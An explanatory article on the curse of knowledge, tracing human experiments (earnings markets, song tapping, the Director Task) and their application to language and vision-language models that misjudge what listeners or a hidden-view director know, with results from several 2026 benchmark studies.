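# The curse of knowledge in language models: how they misjudge what their listeners know

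## The curse of knowledge in people, and what a language model knows privately

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of someone who knows a fact to overestimate how far others know it or can work it out. Economists gave it that name in 1989, after experiments on people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look similar. For example, an airline might set up its customer-service chatbot with a page of instructions that sorts tickets into fare classes A to D and rules out refunds for class C. When a customer asks for a refund, the chatbot replies that, as stated above, class C fares are non-refundable. The reply is correct, and the instructions do appear above it in the text the model works from, but the customer sees only their own question there and has never heard of class C.

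The airline's instructions are private knowledge, meaning something the speaker knows and the listener doesn't. A reply that worked would have started from common ground, which is what two people in a conversation both know and both take each other to know. Grodner and Adler take the term from the psychologist Herbert Clark. If two colleagues have each read the same memo, neither can mention "the second point" and expect the other to follow until each has some reason to think the other has read it.

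### Traders who knew the answer

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, took the name from a suggestion by their colleague Robin Hogarth and gave the idea a form precise enough to measure. Economists had generally assumed that a well-informed party to a deal can work out what a less-informed party will think. Write X for some unknown quantity, I₀ for what the less-informed person knows, and I₁ for what the better-informed person knows, which includes all of I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is then the best forecast of X that anyone could make from I₀ alone. The better-informed person has to forecast that forecast, and the model in the paper is

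E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The value of w should be zero under a rule of probability called the law of iterated expectations, because extra information is of no use for predicting the judgment of someone who lacks it. At w = 1, the forecaster treats everyone as knowing what the forecaster knows. If uninformed people predict that a company will earn $2.00 a share and it earns $3.00, an insider who guesses that they predicted $2.50 has a w of one half.

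To measure w, the experimenters first asked 51 students at the Wharton business school to read investment reports on eight real but obscure companies and predict each one's 1980 earnings. Two months later they showed the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings added, to two new groups of nine students and had them trade an asset that paid out the original students' average prediction. Knowing the true figure could therefore only mislead the traders, who had to ignore it and estimate what people who hadn't seen it had predicted in order to make money.

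The traders did not fully ignore what they knew. Prices settled between the uninformed prediction and the true earnings, and the data rule out both w = 0 and w = 1. When 31 students in Chicago who had not seen the 1980 figures did the same guessing task, their answers scattered evenly around the right one, so the difficulty of guessing what other students think does not explain the traders' error.

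Camerer and colleagues also tested whether money and the chance to learn from mistakes remove the bias, as economists might expect. They gave 32 other Chicago students the true figures and paid them a dollar for each guess within 10 percent of the first group's average. Thirteen of these students heard the right answer after every guess, and they ended up no less biased than the 19 who heard nothing. Judgments after a round of trading, however, showed about half the bias of judgments that people made alone, although the difference was significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seem to have known they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers.

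Diamond Shamrock, one company in the set, illustrates how the bias might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979. The report noted that an acquisition had reduced that year's earnings by about 30 cents a share and should have a smaller effect in 1980. Actual earnings for 1980 were $3.66 a share. Like clues of every kind, the remark about the 30 cents looks strongest to someone who already knows the answer. That person can easily suppose that any attentive reader would have added the 30 cents back, though to a reader who doesn't know the 1980 figure it is one detail among dozens.

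The bias does not always do harm. Camerer and colleagues point out that a seller who assumes buyers can sense a car's defect will ask a lower, fairer price. A more recent theoretical paper, *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge*, models a founder seeking money from an investor. A founder who overestimates what the investor knows about the message's content provides less information, and both sides tend to lose. Overestimating what the investor knows about its context can instead lead to more information and better investments.

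### Tappers, liars and negotiators

Traders in these markets had to guess what other people thought, but they didn't send a message. Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a doctoral dissertation at Stanford, studied people who did. One participant tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song, and another tried to name it. According to *music monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019), a blog post that retells the experiment, the songs came from a list of 25, and the tappers estimated their chance of success before the listener answered. They estimated 50 percent, but listeners recognised 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5 percent.

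Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* gives the usual explanation, that tappers heard the song in their heads as they tapped and assumed the listener heard it too. Their estimates, which were twenty times too high, fit that explanation, but they also fit another. A tapper could know that the listener hears only knocks on a table and still underestimate how hard it is to pick out the song from every tune the listener knows, using rhythm alone.

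A related bias, the illusion of transparency, is the tendency to overestimate how well other people can read one's internal states, such as feelings and intentions. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, found it in liars, among others. People who told lies thought their lies were easier to detect than they were. Liars want to go undetected and tappers want to be understood, but both overestimate how much their audience picks up.

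Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators overestimated how much they had revealed about their preferences. This happened both when negotiators were trying to hide their preferences and when experienced negotiators were trying to convey some of them. A third study ruled out the curse of knowledge as the whole explanation. The curse of knowledge leads people to assume that others know a fact, so it is better treated as separate from the illusion of transparency, which leads people to assume that their state of mind shows, even though the two biases often have similar effects.

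People are prone to the curse in both speech and writing because so much of what a sentence means, including its tone, depends on background. *The Curse of Knowing* repeats an experiment that the psychologist Boaz Keysar published in 1994. Participants had private information suggesting that a speaker was being sarcastic, and they tended to think that an addressee without that information would hear the sarcasm too. Explicitly telling some participants to attend to the addressee's point of view made no difference.

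### How large the effect is

This evidence doesn't show that the bias is strong everywhere, and the effect in the best-known laboratory demonstration has turned out to be smaller than first reported. Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults a story about a girl named Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges them all, so that a red container now stands where the blue one was. Participants judged how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. The right answer is the blue one, whatever the participant knows about the violin's real location. Participants who had learned only that the violin was in "another" container gave the red one a 23 percent chance, while those who had learned that it was in the red one gave it 34 percent.

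In a third version, Denise put the violin in a purple container in a different place, and the effect disappeared. Birch and Bloom concluded that private knowledge distorts people's judgment of others when it suggests an action the other person might plausibly take anyway.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven more times with much larger samples. In their first experiment the effect was absent. In the last and largest, with about 300 people in each condition, the two figures were 17 and 22 percent. Across all seven, the effect of knowing the violin's location was d = 0.20, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The effect in the original study works out to d = 0.469. That study had about 50 people per condition, so it would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting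 an effect as small as the one in the replications.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the task measures what it is meant to. In one of their experiments, people rated the red container higher even when they knew that the violin was in the purple one, or when the story never said that the violin had moved, so knowledge about the red container cannot explain those ratings.

*Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports three later experiments, which found an effect between those two, d = 0.314, for stories about human characters. So adults probably do have the bias in this task, but it is small. This result is too far from that of the tapping study, where people were off by a factor of twenty, for any single number to represent the human curse of knowledge. People reading about Vicki have four containers to choose from and a story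 that states who saw what, while a tapper has to imagine the mind of a listener who doesn't hear the tune.

### Speakers who give away what they should hide

Private knowledge can affect a speaker's wording as well as their judgment. In the standard experiment, two people sit at a table with four shapes between them, and a screen hides one from the listener. The speaker has to describe one of the other three so that the listener can pick it out. Suppose the target is the only triangle the listener can see, and the hidden shape is a larger triangle. "The triangle" would be enough to identify the target, but a speaker who says "the small triangle" inadvertently reveals that there is a larger one.

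In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) told speakers half the time to conceal the hidden shape, which the listener could earn extra points by guessing. Speakers referred to the shape more often with this instruction than without it. If people controlled this sort of leak, the instruction should have reduced it.

Leaks were infrequent in that study, with a size word in roughly a tenth of the descriptions that could contain one. *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody* (Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts, 2011) repeated the study with 42 Dutch speakers and found much higher rates. When told to conceal the information, speakers used telltale size words in 52 percent of descriptions, up from 36 percent, and telltale colour words in 69 percent, up from 56 percent. People often add needless adjectives out of habit, so an adjective alone is not evidence of a leak,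 but the instruction increased only the adjectives that matched the hidden contrast, whether size or colour. Speakers also said these adjectives at a relatively higher pitch than when both people could see everything, and a separate group of raters heard the emphasis.

Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers were most likely to reveal confidential information when they had been both told to keep it secret and given a cash incentive to do so. Wardlow Lane's dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, found the same pattern among sellers in a buying-and-selling task. She advises anyone with a secret to avoid thinking about it.

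These results are compatible with the finding that liars thought themselves easier to read than they were. The liars misjudged what others could detect, while the speakers at the table put information into their sentences, whatever they believed about it, and a person can do both at once.

People mention what only they can see even when nobody has asked them to hide anything. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, had 90 pairs play the game for 40 rounds each. In the plain version, half of all descriptions contained an adjective that contrasted the target with the hidden shape. The rate was 45 percent for speakers who marked which shapes their partner could see before each description, and 29 percent for those who marked which shapes they could see themselves. Neither rate differed significantly from that in the plain version.

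Half is a high rate, but much of it may be habit. Of the 90 speakers, 59 either used such adjectives in every round or never used any. Speakers also said "small triangle" about as often when the hidden shape was a big circle (40 percent), where the comparison has little point, as when it was a big triangle (43 percent). To show that a secret is shaping what a person or a program says, researchers need to know what the speaker would have said without it.

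Other work suggests that speakers often take account of what their listeners know. A University of Edinburgh teaching page, *Common Ground*, describes an experiment in which speakers with unlimited time said "the big triangle" only when both people could see both triangles, but made mistakes when they had to hurry. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, reports that people's utterances in unscripted conversation contain signs of whether they think information is shared or private. Psychologists have not settled how self-centred speakers and listeners are by default. They test listeners with the Director Task, a game in which one person follows instructions from another who cannot see every object.

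### What a language model knows that its listener does not

A chatbot's private knowledge comes from several places, and the listener can lack each kind for a different reason.

| Private knowledge | Where it is while the model writes | Why the listener may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from training | In the weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The listener never learned the subject |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | At the start of the input | Chat interfaces normally don't display it |
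| Retrieved documents | In the input, where a search tool has pasted them | The interface shows a link, or nothing |
| Hidden reasoning, the notes a model writes before it answers | In the text just before the answer | The provider withholds the notes or shows a summary |
| Earlier turns | Further up in the input | Someone else took part in them, or the listener joined late |

Everything in the table except the first row reaches the model in the same form. Software joins the system prompt, the documents, the conversation and any reasoning so far into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token it can draw on everything earlier in the sequence. The airline's instructions are therefore as available to it as the customer's question.

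Special markers in the sequence show where the operator's text stops and the user's begins, but they don't show who can read each passage. A user may see a document that the operator supplied, and may never see a message that another user typed in the same conversation. Training can teach a model that users don't usually see system prompts, and an operator can add a sentence saying so, but that sentence is just more text in the sequence, and the model may not apply it when choosing its words. In the psychologists' experiment, the speaker can see the physical screen that hides a shape from the listener. A model's input has no such screen. In the notation of Camerer and colleagues, the model receives all of I₁ and has to work out which part of it is I₀.

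Facts stored in a model's weights raise a different difficulty. They don't appear in the input, so nobody can mark them there as private, and whether they are private depends on the listener. A pharmacist knows that warfarin thins the blood, but a patient may not. The model has to judge which of the two it is talking to, often from a sentence or two.

Wardlow Lane's advice about secrets is also hard to apply to language models. A person may manage not to think about the hidden triangle for a while, but when an operator puts a secret in the prompt, the model can draw on it at every word it writes.

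Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Camerer and colleagues couldn't make their traders forget the 1980 figures, so they needed a second group of students to find out what someone without the figures would predict, and had to assume that the two groups were otherwise alike. With a language model, a researcher can delete the private text from the input, run the same model again and compare the two answers. This doesn't work for facts in the weights, which researchers can't remove as cleanly.

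When applied to a model, the term "curse of knowledge" describes only its behavior. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect in people, and a model may make the same mistake for different reasons. It may not estimate the customer's knowledge at all, let alone overestimate it. Here the term means only that the model's reply would suit someone who had read the airline's instructions, which the customer has not.

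## How a speaker picks a message, and three ways to misjudge the listener

The airline's chatbot could have gone wrong in three ways. It may have treated the customer as having read the fare rules. It may have recognized that the customer hadn't read them but still expected "class C" to make sense. Or the rules may have influenced its wording without it estimating what the customer knew at all. Adding a line to its instructions saying that customers can't see the rules might fix a chatbot that assumes they can, but would do little for one that already recognizes they can't. Tracing how a speaker gets from what it knows to what it says helps locate the fault.

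Suppose a speaker wants a friend to guess the secret word "volcano" from a one-word hint. The speaker first needs to estimate what the friend knows about the word, which may be only that it is a noun. The speaker then has to predict what the friend would guess from each possible hint. "Lava" would probably lead the friend to "volcano", while "ash" might suggest a cigarette or a tree. Finally, the speaker gives the hint that seems most likely to work. The speaker's estimate of what the listener knows and will infer from a message is its listener model.

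### Choosing words by predicting the listener

In the Rational Speech Act framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, a listener works backwards from the words to the meanings that might have produced them:

L(m|u) ∝ P(m) · S(u|m)

Here u is the utterance and m is a meaning it might have. P(m) is how likely that meaning was before anyone spoke, S(u|m) is the chance that a speaker who meant m would say u, and L(m|u) is the probability the listener gives to m after hearing u. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": multiply the two terms for every possible meaning, then scale the results so that they add up to one. The speaker favours utterances that would lead such a listener to the right meaning:

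S(u|m) ∝ exp(α · [log L(m|u) − cost(u)])

The cost term measures the speaker's effort, such as the length of a description. If every utterance takes the same effort, the right-hand side simplifies to L(m|u) raised to the power α. With α = 1, a speaker is twice as likely to use an utterance that works twice as well. As α grows, the speaker comes closer to always using the best one.

Each formula depends on the other, so the reasoning starts from a literal listener, who keeps every meaning the words fit and doesn't ask why the speaker chose those words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses the example of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a speaker who may say only one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a 50 percent chance each. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said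 "circle", which fits nothing else. With α = 1 and no costs, a speaker would say "blue" half the time for the blue square and only a third of the time for the blue circle, so a listener who allows for this gives the blue square 60 percent. Speaker and listener can reason about each other for any number of rounds, as in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020). In the blue square example, one more round raises the figure to 64 percent.

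This arithmetic is useful even if neither people nor language models actually do it. It separates what the listener knows before the message from how the listener will interpret it, and a speaker can be wrong about either.

### When someone else is listening

A speaker with a secret has to think about two listeners. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) extends the framework to a game in which Alice sends hints to Bob while Eve listens in. Alice and Bob share a list of keywords that Eve has never seen, and Alice wants Bob, but not Eve, to work out which keywords she means. The value to Alice of a message is

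U(u, m) = β · log L_Bob(m|u) + ε · log(1 − L_Eve(m|u))

where β is how much it matters that Bob understands and ε is how much it matters that Eve doesn't. Eve needs two successes to win, so if she has none by the eighth and last turn, a single interception can't hurt and ε falls to zero.

When β and ε both equal 1, ranking hints by this formula is the same as ranking them by the chance that Bob succeeds times the chance that Eve fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob would understand one hint 90 percent of the time and Eve 50 percent, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For a second hint, the chances are 80 and 10 percent, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so Alice should use the second. If she wrongly thinks that Eve has only a 10 percent chance with the first hint, she scores it at 0.81 and picks it. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* derives the general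 result that a wrong estimate of Eve can lead Alice to a worse hint, even if Bob never misunderstands and Alice always picks the hint she rates highest.

Bob's job gets harder too. Alice may avoid the most obvious hint because of Eve, so to interpret Alice's hint correctly, Bob has to estimate what she thinks Eve will guess.

### The curse as a weighted average

The formula that Camerer and colleagues used for earnings forecasts carries over to hints:

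predicted understanding = w · informed view + (1 − w) · uninformed view

The informed view is how guessable the answer looks from the hint to someone who already knows it, and the uninformed view is how guessable it is to someone who doesn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "volcano" looks 90 percent guessable from "ash" to the speaker, but listeners guess it only 40 percent of the time. With w = 0.5, the speaker predicts 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 percent, which is 25 points too high.

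A researcher can also use the formula to calculate w from a prediction. Camerer and colleagues did this by dividing the error in the prediction by the distance between the two views. In this example, that gives (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.5. The method works best when the distance is large. If the hint had looked only 45 percent guessable to the speaker, a five-point change in the prediction would move w from 0 to 1. The informed view is also harder to determine for a hint than for a company's earnings, which anyone can look up.

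The weighted average describes the size of the error but not its cause. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) reports experiments in which people said ambiguous sentences, trying to convey one particular meaning, and overestimated how often listeners understood it. Overhearers who had been told the intended meaning did not consistently make this mistake, so knowledge alone can't explain the speakers' overconfidence. Saying the sentence, or trying to get its meaning across, seems to matter as well. Researchers could run the same comparison on language models by showing the secret and the finished hint to a fresh copy of the model that didn't write the hint.

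### When ignoring the other person's view saves effort

Giving one's own view some weight is sometimes reasonable. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, start from the fact that working out another person's perspective takes effort, which two people in a conversation can share. Someone pointing out their dog in a busy park might say "the little terrier with the blue collar" even if they can see only one dog, because their friend may be able to see others. If the friend can be relied on to consider only dogs they can both see, "the dog" is enough.

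In their mathematical model, each person chooses how much weight to give the other's perspective, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). This scale runs the opposite way from Camerer's w, where 1 is the full curse. More weight makes success more likely but takes more effort. If the model puts no penalty on effort, full weight is best. With a penalty of 0.2 in the model's units, the best weights are 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener, and if the penalty is high enough, the best weight is 0. At 0.36, the simulated speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square". Its words don't change again until 0.72, so extra effort in between would be wasted.

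Hawkins and colleagues had 83 pairs play a describing game over text chat. The speaker had to identify one object in a three-by-three grid. In half the rounds, curtains hid two of the nine cells from the speaker but not from the listener. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, so "the star" was enough to distinguish it from the other objects in view, speakers used 1.3 more words on average if there were curtains. They mostly added the object's texture, and sometimes its colour. A second visible star added only 0.6 words. Speakers were allowing for hidden objects that might not have been there.

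This result supports only half of the argument, because it shows speakers making some effort to account for what a listener might see but doesn't show them economising on that effort. The weight that best fitted their descriptions was close to 1, and a mixture of the two perspectives fitted worse. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the game was too easy for effort to matter, and point to earlier work by other researchers, on a different task, that found a weight near the midpoint.

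Their second experiment, which was harder, looked at the listener's side. It repeated a well-known study in which a speaker asks for "the tape" when both people can see a cassette tape but only the listener can see a roll of sticky tape. Listeners went for the object the speaker couldn't see in 51 percent of the critical rounds when the instructions were scripted, and in 20 percent when speakers chose their own words. Listeners seem to have counted on the speaker to be specific, which the scripted instructions weren't. Their errors also fell from 43 percent in the first critical round to 30 percent in the fourth, which fits the idea that people put in more effort once they find that their partner isn't doing so. But the fall was about the same with and without the script, so practice could explain it.

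The case for saving effort also depends on a partner who will help clear up whatever the speaker leaves unclear. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people stopped to sort out a problem of hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites a study in which people did this less often over a text interface, and even less often when they knew that a machine had produced the words. If a chatbot doesn't explain what class C means, the customer may therefore never ask. The case for saving effort doesn't extend to a speaker's estimate of Eve, because an eavesdropper won't help the speaker clear up a misunderstanding.

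### Which way the error points

Suppose the speaker whose word is "volcano" gives friends only hints that it expects to work at least 60 percent of the time. It gives the hint "ash", expecting 65 percent of friends to guess the word, but only 40 percent do. Now suppose the speaker has to say something related to the word in front of a stranger, and rules out any hint that it expects to reveal the word more than half the time. It rejects "ash", even though the stranger would have guessed the word only 40 percent of the time. Overestimating what listeners can guess makes the speaker's messages to friends too obscure and its secrets safer than they need to be.

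When Bob, a friend, and Eve, an eavesdropper, hear the same hint, too much caution can lead Alice to choose hints that Bob often misses. At w = 1, Alice is fully cursed and treats Eve as if Eve had the keywords, so she expects Eve to understand any hint as well as Bob would. She therefore chooses the hint with the highest value of p × (1 − p), where p is Bob's chance of understanding it. That value peaks at p = 0.5, so she prefers hints that Bob understands only half the time.

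So a pure curse of knowledge shouldn't normally make a speaker give secrets away, but it can when the speaker has to choose between two hints. Suppose an alternative to "ash" looks 60 percent guessable to the speaker and is actually 55 percent guessable. With w = 0.5, the speaker predicts 57.5 percent, judges the alternative safer than "ash", and so picks the hint that strangers guess more often. Its prediction is still higher than the true figure, whereas a speaker who leaks because it thinks a hint is more obscure than it is would predict too low a figure. We can distinguish these cases by comparing the speaker's predictions with listeners' actual guesses, but not by counting leaked secrets.

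People can also reveal secrets without misjudging the listener. In bargaining experiments that Camerer and colleagues cite, only one side knew how much money there was to divide. That side could have fully exploited its advantage by making the same offer whatever the sum, but it offered more when there was more to share. A sense of fairness might explain this, but the offers still gave away information about the sum. Another example is the speakers who said "small triangle" more often when told to hide the larger one. If they had only overestimated what the listener could work out, they should have avoided the word "small".

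### Access errors, inference errors and output leaks

A speaker makes an access error when it treats the listener as having information that only the speaker has. The airline's chatbot makes this error if it assumes the customer has read the fare rules.

A speaker makes an inference error when it knows what information the listener has but misjudges what the listener will work out from a message. The song tappers may have made this error by overestimating what a listener could work out from a rhythm. A speaker trying to keep the word "Saturn" secret underestimates the listener if it knows the listener has been told the topic is planets but still thinks "rings" is a safe hint.

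In an output leak, the speaker's private knowledge shapes the text itself, whatever the speaker believes about the listener. For example, "the small triangle" is an output leak if the hidden triangle prompted the word "small", even if the speaker is sure the listener can't see the hidden triangle.

In an access error, the speaker wrongly puts its own information into P(m), the listener's starting point. In an inference error, P(m) is right but L(m|u) is wrong. An output leak can happen even when both are right. The curse of knowledge covers access errors and inference errors that overestimate the listener. It doesn't cover underestimates or output leaks, which are more likely explanations when a secret gets out.

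Abbaschian divides misunderstandings differently, into eleven mechanisms. One of them, common-ground overestimation, is close to an access error. Another is the listener's failure to draw the intended inference, whereas an inference error is the speaker's failure to foresee what the listener will infer. Output leaks have no obvious place in that scheme, because Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a gap between the meaning a speaker wanted to convey and the meaning a listener recovered, and an eavesdropper who guesses the secret has understood correctly.

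Each error calls for its own measurement:

| Error | What to measure | What the error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Access error | The model's answer when asked what information the listener has | It credits the listener with private knowledge |
| Inference error | The model's prediction of the listener's guess, and the guesses of real listeners | It is right about what the listener has, but its predictions are too high or too low |
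| Output leak | Texts written with the private information, without it, and with a different secret | The text changes with the secret when it shouldn't |

The question about access has to come first, because a wrong prediction could come from either an access error or an inference error. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, after Alice has given her hints, the experimenters ask her to predict what Eve will guess. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) includes a measure of output leaks restricted to cases where the model has correctly stated what its character knows, which rules out an access error as the cause.

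Comparing texts reveals a leak only where the text should be independent of the secret word, as in a story on an unrelated subject, because any useful hint changes with the secret. Asking a model about the listener has limits too, because it can answer correctly and then not use the answer when it writes. *Decrypto* reports that models often ignore the penalty for an interception when they choose hints, which is like setting ε to zero. Testing their predictions wouldn't detect this, but researchers could remove Eve from the game and check whether the hints change.

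The choice of listener also matters. A fresh copy of the model without the private text is a convenient stand-in for someone who hasn't seen it, but it has the same training. In an example from *Decrypto*, the keywords include "star" and "jazz", and the hint "fusion" fits both, since fusion powers stars and is also a style of jazz. A player who has never heard of nuclear fusion would think only of jazz. A copy of the model knows the physics, so a hint could pass the test with the copy and still fail with that player.

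## Acting on what the other person can see

Listeners have private knowledge too. Suppose a diner asks a companion across the table for "the small glass". The companion can see three glasses, but a bottle hides the smallest from the diner, who must therefore mean the smaller of the other two. Passing the hidden glass would be an egocentric error, a choice that is right from one's own view but wrong from the other person's. The companion could make this mistake because of an access error, by assuming that the diner can see all three glasses.

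The Director Task recreates this situation in an experiment. Psychologists designed it for people, and in 2026 several groups gave versions of it to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

### Reaching for the hidden candle

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) sat a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots. The director, a research assistant following a script, told the participant how to rearrange the objects in the grid to match a photograph. Some slots had backs that hid their contents from the director. In one round, the grid held three candles, and the smallest was in one of these hidden slots. When the director said "the small candle", it had to mean the smaller of the other two.

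The 20 participants reached for the hidden object in 23 percent of such rounds. In about a quarter of those cases they stopped themselves, and in the rest they picked it up and moved it. They never reached for the slot when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey instead of the candle. An eye tracker showed that, on average, they first looked at the hidden object 0.6 seconds before the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than when the slot held the monkey.

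Some participants may have lost track of what the director could see, so in a second experiment, 40 new participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves. They still reached for those objects 20 percent of the time. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes start from their own view and then correct it using what they know about the other person.

Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004), in *Perspective taking in children and adults*, argued that children start out no more egocentric than adults but are worse at correcting for it. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Epley and colleagues' version of the task, children with an average age of about six made egocentric reaches 52 percent of the time and adults 24 percent, and it uses these figures as a reference point for models.

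Scripted instructions probably raise these error rates, since the listeners in Hawkins and colleagues' version made far fewer of these errors when speakers chose their own words. Practice may also help. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel and Cole (2025) point to some evidence that the bias fades as people get used to taking different viewpoints.

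The original procedure made it clear to participants that the director would refer only to objects both people could see, and this matters for models. The director's photograph had the same slots blocked out, and participants swapped roles with the director for a practice round.

### Nine models and a hidden block

Zhang and colleagues replaced the candles with coloured blocks. Each of their 12 computer-drawn scenes shows blocks on a table, a director on the far side, and a partition that hides one block from the director. If it hides the largest of three blocks, the director's instruction to "move the largest block to the right" refers to the medium one.

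For every scene, nine models answered three separate prompts without first writing out their reasoning. One prompt asked which blocks the director could see, and another asked which block to move. The third asked both questions, starting with the one about visibility. Each model answered each prompt three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Lists what the director sees (of 12) | Moves the right block (of 12) | Moves the right block when asked about visibility first (of 12) |
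|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

The nine models moved the right block in 12.0 percent of trials on average, but Gemini 3.0 Pro was right every time, Claude Opus 4.7 was right once, and the other seven were never right. A guess among three blocks would be right a third of the time, so those seven weren't guessing. In 77.8 percent of trials the models chose the hidden block, which is the right choice from their own side of the table.

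A model could also fail because it can't tell which block is largest or doesn't understand the instruction. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran two controls, one without the partition and one with the director on the model's side of the table. In both, the block that looked largest to the model was the right answer. They tested seven of the nine models, leaving out Qwen 3.5 Plus and Kimi K2.6 because they were slow. All seven got at least 11 of 12 right in each control. This shows that they can tell which block is largest, but a model that only ever considered its own view would also pass.

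Adding a fourth block made little difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro stayed at 12 of 12, five models stayed at or near zero, and Grok 4.3 rose from 0 to 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against overload, because a model that had trouble tracking the blocks should do worse with more of them. But six of the seven models already scored at or near zero with three blocks, so their scores could hardly fall.

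Asking the models about visibility before they moved a block raised the share of correct moves to 59.3 percent. The abstract describes this as reasoning rescuing several models, but the only reasoning added was an answer to one question. The paper reports no separate run in which the models could think freely before choosing a block. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 correct moves to 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the right block in 10 scenes but listed the visible blocks correctly in only 7, so it sometimes succeeded despite getting the first question wrong.

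Zhang and colleagues liken the models to children rather than adults. On average, the models scored 59 points higher at listing what the director sees than at moving the right block. In earlier human studies, this gap was about 44 points for adults and between 59 and 72 for people aged 7 to 17. The comparison is weak because the gap can be small when both scores are low. Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 42 points, close to the adults', but it never moved the right block.

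### When asking about the view makes things worse

A few months later, *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect, even though three researchers worked on both papers. Its scenes show three or four cubes with a number painted on each, and in the main set of 160 the partition always hides the largest cube. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to give the number of the cube it will move. In one version of the prompt, a question about what the director can see comes before that request. The other version is identical except that it omits the question. Each model answered each version 800 times.

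The table gives the share of answers that chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt includes a question about visibility and a statement of what the director knows and is referring to.

| Model | Without the visibility question | With it | With it and the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
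| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

The question made the error more common in seven of these nine models, by 12 to 88 percentage points, and had no clear effect on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, which Guo and colleagues tested only with the question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 answers.

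Distraction by an extra question doesn't seem to explain the errors, because when Guo and colleagues instead asked five of the GPT models how many blocks were on the table, the error rate changed by at most 5.4 percentage points. The models hadn't lost track of the director's view either, since their lists of what the director could see were mostly right. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in 63 of 800 answers when the second question was which block the director *meant*, but in 730 when it was which block the model would *move*.

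Guo and colleagues suggest that the first question changes how a model interprets the second, and they compare this to a known effect in surveys. People asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have just covered it. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may interpret the next question, about its own move, as being about its own view.

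Two further results fit this account. Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" cut hidden-block choices in all six GPT models in the table, by 12 to 76 points. The second result comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which returns the reasoning it writes before it answers. With the visibility question, it interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39 percent of its reasoning texts, compared with 12 percent without the question. It then chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases it had written that the director couldn't see that block. This evidence comes from only one model, and a model's written reasoning isn't always what produced its answer, but it makes it unlikely that the model had lost track of the partition.

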